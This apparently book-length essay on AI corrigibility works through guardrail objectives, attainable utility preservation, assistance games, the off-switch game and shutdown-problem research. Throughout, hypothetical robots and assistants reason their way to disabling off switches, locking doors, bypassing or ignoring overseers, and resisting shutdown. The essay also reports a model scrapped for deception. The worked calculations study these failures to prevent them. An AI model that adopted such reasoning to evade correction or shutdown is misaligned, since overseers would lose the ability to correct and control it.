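Suppose the coffee robot's designers add a penalty of 100 points for disabling the off switch. The robot could still lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, losing only half a point, as it does for any extra job. It would then score 9.5, compared with 9 if it left the door open. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, and then perhaps one for hiding the key, but each rule covers only an action that somebody has thought of. They could instead penalise any action that makes it harder for people to switch the robot off, which is closer to what they want. But then they have to define "harder"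 for every situation the robot's world model can represent.

LeCun's method works for much of engineering, and it worked for the driving researchers, who watched their cars and fixed the rewards. But it relies on people being able to add the new term to the objective. A planner with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that too, since it would pursue something else if its objective changed. Tarsney gives the standard example of a paperclip maximiser, which expects fewer paperclips if people change its objective. Their disagreement, like the later one between Silver and Byrnes, is mainly about how long people will be able to correct the machine.

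LeCun later made safeguards part of an agent's architecture. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine with a learned world model and a separate module that calculates costs, some of them fixed by the designers. In talks since then, he has called this approach objective-driven AI. The machine uses the world model to predict the results of a sequence of actions and adds up their costs. Some costs measure how far the machine is from completing its task. Others, called guardrail objectives, measure things such as danger to people nearby. The machine searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

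Guardrails have an advantage over training a network to behave well, because they enter the calculation every time the machine plans and a user can't persuade it to ignore them. An engineer can see that the machine rejected a plan because the predicted harm to bystanders was too high. Guardrails also add terms to the objective, which can help even if the weights are rough. In the two-attribute world, a small weight on y kept the robot from using it all up.

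But a guardrail is still part of the written objective, so it can be wrong like any other part. CARLA's reward function penalized collision damage, but the weight on that penalty was far too small. In LeCun's design the world model is learned, so the guardrail has to detect danger in a representation that its designers may not be able to read. If the model fails to predict that a knife will hit someone, the cost for hitting people stays at zero. The machine searches for plans with low total cost, which makes it good at finding plans whose danger the guardrails miss.

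### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Turner's thesis tries to avoid listing safeguards one by one. In attainable utility preservation, designers keep the objective they have written and add a penalty for any action that changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other objectives. In outline, the agent maximises

reward for the task − λ × average |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

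Here Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on the i-th auxiliary objective after taking the action, or after doing nothing for a step. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for changes. Because of the vertical bars, the penalty is the same for gaining an ability as for losing one.

Turner gives the example of a factory robot with a badly written reward. If the robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward and lose very little, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. A robot that stays able to pursue many different objectives probably also stays able to pursue the right one, so people can still fix their mistake. In Turner's thesis, the penalty produced cautious, effective behaviour in small grid worlds even when the auxiliary objectives were random. It also worked in more complicated environments based on Conway's Game of Life,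 a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die.

The penalty also discourages a robot from seizing control. If doing nothing at the fork means someone switches the robot off, it has to disable the switch to stay on. For a random auxiliary objective, the robot could achieve the best of three draws if it stays on and a single draw if it doesn't. The average absolute difference between them is 0.35. If the kitchen is worth 1 on the written objective and being off is worth 0, the penalty outweighs the gain once λ is above about 2.9. The designers don't have to mention the switch or foresee the robot locking the door, because that would change its abilities just as much.

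The designers have to choose λ, and the value they need depends on how much the robot stands to gain. If the kitchen were worth 10, λ would have to be above 29. A large λ also discourages useful work, and with a very large one the robot would hardly move, because nearly anything worth doing changes what it could do next.

The penalty can miss harm because it measures the agent's abilities, not people's welfare. A robot that played loud music all night would keep the household awake, but the penalty would be small because the robot could stop at any time and its abilities would hardly change. The penalty also misses any harm that the world model leaves out. If the watering controller's model contained only soil and crops, the penalty wouldn't protect the villagers' well. Comparing actions with doing nothing can also mislead. If a machine runs a power grid, doing nothing for a step may cause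 a blackout, and the penalty would then discourage the machine from preventing it.

Turner's thesis describes the problem of side effects as a game between a person and a machine. The machine doesn't know the true objective at first, and the person tells it later. Until then, the machine's best policy is to do well on average across all the objectives the person might have in mind. Turner doesn't claim to have a method that reliably stops agents from seeking power.

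## Making the agent uncertain about what people want

Russell's remedy for the King Midas problem, like the game that Turner's thesis describes, has the machine start work before it knows the true objective. Designers give the agent a probability distribution over the objectives people might have instead of trying to write down the true one. The agent narrows this distribution as it learns more.

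Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his reason for giving up on a complete written objective. Nobody could include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. His book *Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates. In slightly different words, they are:

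1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, ultimately, from how people behave.

The machine still has a fixed objective, but it doesn't know what that objective is. It also isn't meant to want for itself the things people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot that learns that people want coffee shouldn't start wanting coffee.

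### When uncertainty makes a difference

Uncertainty alone may not change what the agent does. Suppose the tidying robot's designers give it a 5% probability that the household values the vase at 20 points and a 95% probability that nobody minds if it breaks. The expected loss from breaking it is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, so the robot behaves exactly like one with a fixed penalty of 1. The direct route scores 5 and the detour scores 4, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

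*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the general point that if an agent can never learn more about the objective, designers can replace the distribution over possible objectives with its average and get an ordinary planning problem with a fixed objective. This replacement is no longer valid if the agent can receive more evidence about the objective.

Suppose the robot can ask the household about the vase, and the interruption lowers its score by half a point. If the household says the vase matters, the robot takes the detour and scores 4. Otherwise it takes the direct route and scores 6.

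| Probability that the vase matters | Direct route | Detour | Ask first | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8 | 4 | 5.5 | direct route |
| 5% | 5 | 4 | 5.4 | ask |
| 30% | 0 | 4 | 4.9 | ask |
| 80% | −10 | 4 | 3.9 | detour |

The robot asks whenever the probability that somebody values the vase is between about 3% and 75%. A robot with a fixed penalty would never ask, whatever the penalty, because no answer could change its plan. The uncertain robot still isn't perfectly safe. At 1% it drives straight ahead, and in one out of a hundred such houses it breaks a vase that somebody valued.

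### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. Researchers now mostly call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states S, and a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_R
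- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on what both players do
- a set Θ of possible objectives, each identified by a parameter θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a distribution P₀(s, θ) over the starting state and the objective
- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step they observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected discounted reward. The human's policy can depend on θ, while the robot's can depend only on what it has seen so far.

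The robot learns about θ by Bayes' rule. After seeing the human take action a_H in state s, its new probability for θ is

P(θ | s, a_H) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ π_H(a_H | s, θ′) P(θ′)

Here π_H(a_H | s, θ) is the human model, the probability that a person whose objective is θ would take action a_H in state s. A common choice is to model people as noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how good the action is for them. With a large β they nearly always pick the best action, and with β = 0 they pick at random.

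While the tidying robot is charging, it sees someone in the household carry rubbish to the bin by the detour. Take β = 1 and the same points as before. If the vase matters, the detour is worth 4 to this person and the direct route −14, so the model predicts the detour almost with certainty. If it doesn't matter, the direct route is worth 6, and the model gives the detour a probability of only 0.119. Starting from 5%, the probability that the vase matters becomes

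0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.119) ≈ 0.31

If the person takes the detour again, the probability rises to 0.79. The robot then goes round the vase without asking, because the person's two trips to the bin have given it the evidence the designers lacked about whether the vase matters. The update couldn't have helped if the designers had set the probability that the vase matters to exactly zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero.

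### Why the human is a player

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, people have a reason to teach, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with an example. A person can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

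Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is higher. When the robot sees two staples, it knows that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It can learn nothing more, so it does best by acting as if θ were 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 75 on average. The even mix, which would have been its best choice without watching the person, is worth 50.

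Someone who ignored the robot would make only the more valuable item, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 points and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, whereas a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of both, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 points at first and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

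The person teaches and the robot learns because doing so raises their shared payoff, even though the reward has no term for either. But this makes the designers' job harder, because their model of the human now has to predict how people behave towards a machine that is learning from them.

Solving these games exactly also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a game can be turned into a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state, and that the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for θ. But each "action" in that planning problem has to specify what the human would do under every possible θ. With three human actions and 20 possible objectives, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations, before counting the robot's own actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan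 and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor without losing optimality. Its method uses the fact that the human already knows everything relevant, and it drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

### The distribution as a component

In a well-founded agent, the distribution over objectives is one more component with a known semantics. If the agent's uncertainty about the objective is independent of its uncertainty about the state, the expected utility of an action becomes

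EU(a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′; θ)

where b(θ) is the probability the agent currently gives to objective θ. An engineer can read b(θ) in the same way as the watering controller's probability that the soil is dry. To see the value of asking a question, the planner must also look ahead to how b(θ) would change after each possible answer.

Such an agent can still be proved optimal, but the proof now also assumes that the prior and the human model are right. However, the agent can now correct a mistake in the distribution as it operates, so the mistake needn't be permanent.

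*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant built along these lines. Its human model is a probabilistic program in which a person picks a goal, works out a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and carries out their own part with some noise. The person may also say something that summarises a few steps of the plan. Given what a real person did and said, CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

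The program uses a language model only to estimate how probable a sentence is as a way of phrasing a particular command. An engineer can't explain how the model produces that estimate but knows what the estimate means, as with the networks inside AlphaGo.

This lets CLIPS interpret vague requests. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", it infers that they want three of each. In another test, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, and there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want, because it works for either goal.

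Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also corrected a mistake in earlier models of cooperation, which treated the assistant's own actions as evidence about the person's plan. An assistant that had stood still could infer that the person's goal must need no help, and keep standing still. CLIPS uses only the human's actions as evidence. Having an update formula is a practical advantage because an engineer can find errors like this by reading it.

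They tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles, in which the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 chores in a simulated home:

| System | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Same, home | Plan length relative to CLIPS, puzzles | Same, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same method, words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Same method, actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
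| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |

No system could reach 1, because some goals were impossible to tell apart. On the puzzles, CLIPS's conclusions also correlated closely with those of 100 human participants, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help.

The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4V is an old system that saw only the final picture of each puzzle and had no worked examples. The plan lengths also make CLIPS look somewhat better than it is, because the person being helped was simulated and followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. The comparisons with versions that use only words or only actions are more informative, because those versions use the same method with less evidence.

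CLIPS considers every possible goal one by one, which works for four gems but not for everything a household might want. It also can't ask questions, because its planner doesn't look ahead to what it might learn. With the vase, it would have to choose between the first two columns of the earlier table.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

People will go on writing objectives, and writing one is also a kind of behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written objective as an observation about the true one and interpret it in the light of where its designers expected to use it. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the environment they had in mind:

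P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment)

The number β now measures how good the designers are at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true objective given the written one.

For the tidying robot, suppose the designers could have written either of two objectives, one that omits the vase and one that takes off 20 points for breaking it. They chose the first. How much that reveals depends on the room they had in mind:

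| | Room without a vase | Room with a vase on the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of omitting the vase if it matters | 50% | about 1 in 66 million |
| Chance of omitting the vase if it doesn't | 50% | 88% |
| Probability that it matters, starting from 5% | 5% | about 1 in a billion |

In a room without a vase, both written objectives produce the same behaviour, so the designers had no reason to prefer one to the other. The omission is therefore no evidence, and the probability stays at 5%. If there had been a vase in the way, designers who cared about it would have noticed the robot breaking it, so the omission would show that nobody minded. The ordinary planner gives the vase a value of zero in both cases. To improve on this, an engineer has to record where the objective was meant to apply, which is usually much easier than listing everything that matters.

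At 5%, though, a robot that maximises expected value and can't ask will still take the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. One version judges each route by its worst score under any objective that remains plausible. The direct route then scores −14 and the detour 4, so the robot takes the detour and leaves the vase intact.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that encounters lava, though its designer had considered only grass and dirt paths. A robot that follows the written objective literally drives straight through, because the objective puts no penalty on lava. A risk-averse robot that is uncertain about the true objective goes around it, even when the designer has built no lava detector and the robot must reason from raw sensor readings. The paper reports that this approach "substantially outperforms"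 a literal reading of the objective, though it was tested only in small grid worlds with a simulated designer.

This kind of caution can stop a robot from doing its task. If every route to the bin crosses something the designers never considered, such as a rug, a robot that plans for the worst case may stay in its cupboard. A robot that was also able to ask could find out whether crossing the rug is acceptable.

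### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible objectives. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. A person in a Minecraft-like world builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten kinds of block, counting air. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

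PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, failed to produce a useful assistant. Most of the blocks an assistant places early in training are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. A simulated human finished 71% of a house in 200 actions when working alone, and 72% in 203 actions with the PPO assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building. Although they were studying how to avoid mistakes in specifying rewards, they made the same kind of mistake as P25's reward for not being thirsty.

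AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, by training a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A tree search uses these estimates to compare plans. AssistanceZero and the same simulated human finished 80% of the house. The human needed only 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

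They also compared it with the ways developers usually train assistants, using a more capable simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action, like autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

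Real people then built the same house with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. With AssistanceZero, they also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. When someone removed one wrong block, the assistant often removed similar ones, which participants specifically praised.

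The experiment doesn't compare solving the assistance game with full reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method doesn't fit the task well, because raters would have to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. Their results therefore show that solving the assistance game beats imitation in this setting, but not that it beats the training used for today's chatbots.

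AssistanceZero is also much less readable than CLIPS. CLIPS calculates its probabilities exactly from a written program but can handle only as many goals as it can list. AssistanceZero handles far more goals by using a network that has learned to estimate the probabilities and may get them wrong. Those probabilities still have a clear meaning, such as how likely it is that a given place should hold a brick. But the trained assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly, so an assistance game can produce an agent that nobody can read.

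Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant could score well by asking good questions, but not by merely fooling the simulated person. In training, however, the judge's verdict would be a written objective, and a capable assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

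### Russell's position in 2026

OpenAI decided to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell responded, "I think it's about time," according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, published in early October 2026.

According to a longer account on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said he first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regretted it. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, and he called that goal unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

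Under Russell's second principle, a machine starts out not knowing what people want. It keeps receiving evidence about this while it works, and a single alignment step before release would leave that evidence out. An assistance game gives the machine a reason to keep correcting its idea of the objective and, as Russell and others argue, to let people switch it off, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever have the objective exactly right.

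Russell also acknowledged that much work remained. In a footnote to his 2023 Senate testimony, he described assistance games as a general theoretical framework for provably safe and beneficial AI, but said the technology was "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as a template that regulators could require. InternetUA reports no change in this view. In 2026 he asked for compulsory government certification before release, as for passenger aircraft, which would make developers responsible for showing safety whatever design they used. AssistanceZero, which he co-wrote, appeared between the two statements. It is a large advance on games with fewer than 20 possible goals, but its assistant helps people build houses out of blocks, and a regulator seems unlikely to require a design on that evidence.

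## When uncertainty makes an agent accept being switched off

The idea that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off comes from a small assistance game between a person and a robot, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose the tidying robot finds a stack of old papers and is thinking of throwing it out. It has three options:

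- It can act, which means throwing the papers out without giving anyone a chance to stop it, if necessary by disabling its off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can ask, which means announcing the plan and waiting while the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let U be the value of the plan to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive a payoff of U if the papers go and 0 if they stay.

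### Why asking a rational person is never worse

A robot that doesn't ask gets the average value of U if it acts and 0 if it switches itself off. The best it can do is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it asks, a rational person lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so the payoff is max(U, 0) in every case. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than E[U] or 0 either:

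E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good and could be bad, however unequal the chances.

Suppose the papers are clutter with probability 0.7 and somebody's research notes with probability 0.3. Throwing them out is worth 10 points if they are clutter and −15 if they are notes. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points. If it asks first, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points, because the person will stop it if the papers are notes. The 4.5-point difference is the expected loss that the person prevents.

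For this to work, the robot has to treat a press of the switch as information. If lightning, which is unrelated to what the papers are worth, might cut the power, and the plan went ahead with probability p, waiting would be worth 2.5p, which is never more than acting. The coffee robot that disabled its switch calculated this way because its world model contained nothing about why a person might interrupt.

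### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes keep what they should throw out and approve what they should stop. If the person errs with probability e either way, asking is worth

7 × (1 − e) − 4.5 × e = 7 − 11.5e

This equals the 2.5 points for acting when e is about 0.39. The robot asks if e is lower and throws the papers out without asking if e is higher.

A robot that is certain the papers are clutter values acting at 10 and asking at 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of human error makes it act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove generally that a robot that is sure of the objective has no reason to keep its switch available unless it believes the person never errs, and even then asking is only as good as acting. They don't think this is always a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

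People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose someone's chance of approving a plan rises smoothly with its value, and suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then the advantage of asking is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of a correction)

The slope is how fast the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections aren't random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if they were random.

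*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the bell curve and treats a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. There are then four possible games, depending on whether the plan is good and whether the person judges it correctly. When the person judges correctly, the two players want the same thing, and asking is part of an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither would gain by changing alone. When the person errs, one player's gain is the other's loss, and asking is never part of an equilibrium. The robot can't tell which game it is in, so it has to average over all four.

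Its best choice then depends on just five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each of those cases. (The theorem as printed has one of these chances the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.) If the person rejects good plans at a rate f and approves bad ones at a rate g, asking about the papers is worth

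7 × (1 − f) − 4.5 × g

Someone who approves everything has f = 0 and g = 1, so asking them is worth 2.5, the same as acting. So the robot has no reason to bypass a person who approves every good plan, however many bad ones they let through. But it bypasses someone who approves no bad plans if they turn down more than 64% of good ones. The robot has less reason to ask this second overseer, even though they are the safer one when plans could do serious harm.

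Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, so that it asks more often, also makes it less useful. The loss grew with the number of plans the robot had to choose from. A robot with no idea what people want can't tell which plan to propose. The researchers conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

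### Listening to the answer and ignoring it

A robot that is told to keep the papers could in principle throw them out anyway. It would want to do this when the rejected plan still has a positive expected value, which is when 7e is greater than 4.5 × (1 − e). This happens when the error rate e exceeds about 0.39. The robot also stops asking above this rate, and so avoids being given an instruction it would prefer to disobey.

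Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses this gap between learning and deferring to question how much the game establishes. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always matches her preferences. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

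Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or be wrong about what she wants, so the error rate could easily exceed 1.2%. Rob tolerates so little error because he was already 90% sure she would like the hotel, which made asking only half a point better than booking. For any error rate above zero, Neth can set Rob's initial confidence high enough that he won't ask. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would be glad to hear Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel even if she said no.

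Rob's decision can be sensible if his beliefs about Alice are reasonable, as in the case of the car with the toddler. But designers made the machine uncertain because they couldn't write down the right objective, and Neth thinks it is presumably just as hard to write down the right prior, meaning the probabilities the agent starts with. He worries most about irreversible plans, such as Russell's example of stopping climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough in such a plan would carry it out without asking first.

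Neth also questions whether the agent would want to learn at all. The result about asking resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good assumed that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes lead an agent to avoid information because it might be misleading. The risk-averse robot that went round the vase used one cautious rule, judging each option by its worst result. Faced with the papers and a person who might err, it would value both acting and asking at −15, and would switch itself off without asking.

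Exact updating by Bayes' rule also takes too much computation for any large problem, so a real agent would have some reason to doubt that it will update correctly. That doubt can make it rational to refuse free information. The designer of a well-founded agent can at least choose the decision rule and know what it is, but the agent still can't update exactly on large problems. CLIPS avoided this limit only by considering a handful of goals.

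Neth thinks anyone who wants provably beneficial machines faces a dilemma. Strong guarantees require strong assumptions about the agent and the person, which may not hold for any real machine. Weaker assumptions apply widely but don't guarantee much. He also thinks there is a substantial probability, which he doesn't estimate, that machines will fail to defer, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

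### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters, but a more capable machine will often know things its owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) gives each player only part of the relevant information and assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has some code, and it knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

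| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (does nothing useful) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is old or new. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, which yields 1 point on average. The assistant does better by running old code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asking only about new code. This yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly, and knows that the person is rational, still bypasses them half the time.

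If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always ask without losing anything, and if the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask. Garber and colleagues prove that, between these extremes, telling the person more or showing the assistant less can make the assistant ask less often. Asking also gives the person information (in the example, that the code is new), so a change in what either side knows can change which questions are worth asking.

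Full communication solves the problem in the file example. If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could decide every time, and the average would rise to 2. But a more limited channel can make the best assistant ask the person less often. A machine with millions of observations may not be able to pass on everything relevant to someone with a minute to decide.

The result also depends on there being no penalty for asking. With a perfectly rational person, the robot would stop asking about the papers if the penalty were more than 4.5 points. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for both the machine's question and the person's checking, and gives each side private information. In its off-switch example, a machine that asks every time does worse than one that asks only when its own information points to a possible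 problem. Asking every time adds penalties, and it also means that a question no longer warns the person of a problem, so the person may shut down a good plan along with the bad ones.

Hadfield-Menell's group noted another limitation of their game, in which the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Suppose the robot could run its own test on the papers, and the test was wrong 5% of the time while the person was wrong 10% of the time. Running the test would be worth about 6.4, compared with about 5.9 for asking the person, so the robot might disable its switch, run the test and then decide. A machine that had learned everything it could about people's preferences would no longer have a reason to ask.

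*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that in practice most AI systems have settled goals rather than uncertainty about what their goals should be. If so, the off-switch result wouldn't apply to most of them. There are competing conjectures, and designers of well-founded agents can build in the uncertainty themselves, while people who train a neural network can't be sure of doing so.

### Uncertainty as a reason to keep options open

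In the game from Turner's thesis, a person tells the machine its objective only after it has started work. Turner compares this to an empty restaurant, which does best to be ready for many different orders before any customer arrives. He proves that the machine's best plan balances the reward it earns before it is told, averaged over all the objectives it considers possible, with the reward it is able to earn afterward. The average of that later reward over the possible objectives is POWER.

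If there is a fixed chance p of being told at each step, an ordinary planner can find the best policy. Engineers give it this reward for being in state s:

(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V\*(s)]

E[R(s)] is the average reward for being in s, and E[V\*(s)] is the average of the most reward the machine could collect from s onwards if it knew the objective. The planner also has to multiply its discount factor by 1 − p. If the machine knows so little that every state has the same average reward, then only E[V\*(s)] distinguishes one state from another, and the machine keeps its POWER high.

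This can be useful, and it motivated the penalty in attainable utility preservation. In the thesis, Turner tested that penalty in two small grid worlds by revealing the objective halfway through each run. In a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner permanently, the penalised agent beat an ordinary one on 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In another, where the agent could bump into a pedestrian, the penalised agent won on only 493, and Turner doesn't know why the results differ. The theory also suggests setting the size of such a penalty to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of being told the objective at each step. The penalty therefore shrinks if the agent expects to wait longer, although the thesis states the opposite.

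But Turner warns that an agent that keeps its options open "may prevent us from correcting it" if it shares an environment with people. In the earlier example with an off state, three rooms and random rewards, a robot that will learn the objective while it is on can expect a long-run reward of 0.75 per step if it stays on and 0.5 if someone switches it off. An uncertain robot that expects to be told its objective therefore has the same reason to disable its off switch as most robots with a fixed objective.

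In the off-switch game, the robot accepts being switched off because of what it believes about the person pressing the switch. If the person presses it only when being off is the best of the four states, a robot that leaves its switch alone always ends up in the best state, which is worth 0.8 on average. Disabling the switch is worth only 0.75. If the presses are unrelated to the objective, the robot loses an average of a quarter of a point per step from each one, and it does better to prevent them. Uncertainty therefore makes the robot accept shutdown only if it believes that a press is good evidence that being off is best, and otherwise gives it another reason to stay on.

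### Building deference in

Deference would be more reliable if it didn't depend on the machine's beliefs. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent would also have to pass this function on to any agents it built. None of the proposals they examined met all these conditions.

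One idea was to make the agent indifferent to being switched off. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes people guarding an AI with explosives they can detonate. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator, unless its designers could make it not care whether the explosives went off. Designers can aim for this by giving the agent, when someone switches it off, exactly the reward it would have expected if left on. For the coffee robot, that means 10 points for being off. Earlier, the reward that made this robot leave its switch alone depended on how often people interrupted it, but 10 points works at any frequency.

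Indifference doesn't make a robot cooperative, though. The robot would not give up even half a point to repair a broken switch, and it might disable the switch if doing so didn't lower its score. A LessWrong page, also called *Utility indifference*, describes a flaw in one version of the formula. The payment subtracts the best score the agent could get after the button is pressed, so the agent can raise its total by making that score worse. The page advises against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function.

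The difficulty is not limited to one formula. *The shutdown problem* (2024) contains three theorems about agents that meet a few conditions which look harmless. Such agents will often interfere with the button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get it pressed, and will accept a loss to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since people might want it to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. It also limits the duty to accept shutdown to circumstances that designers would have to specify.

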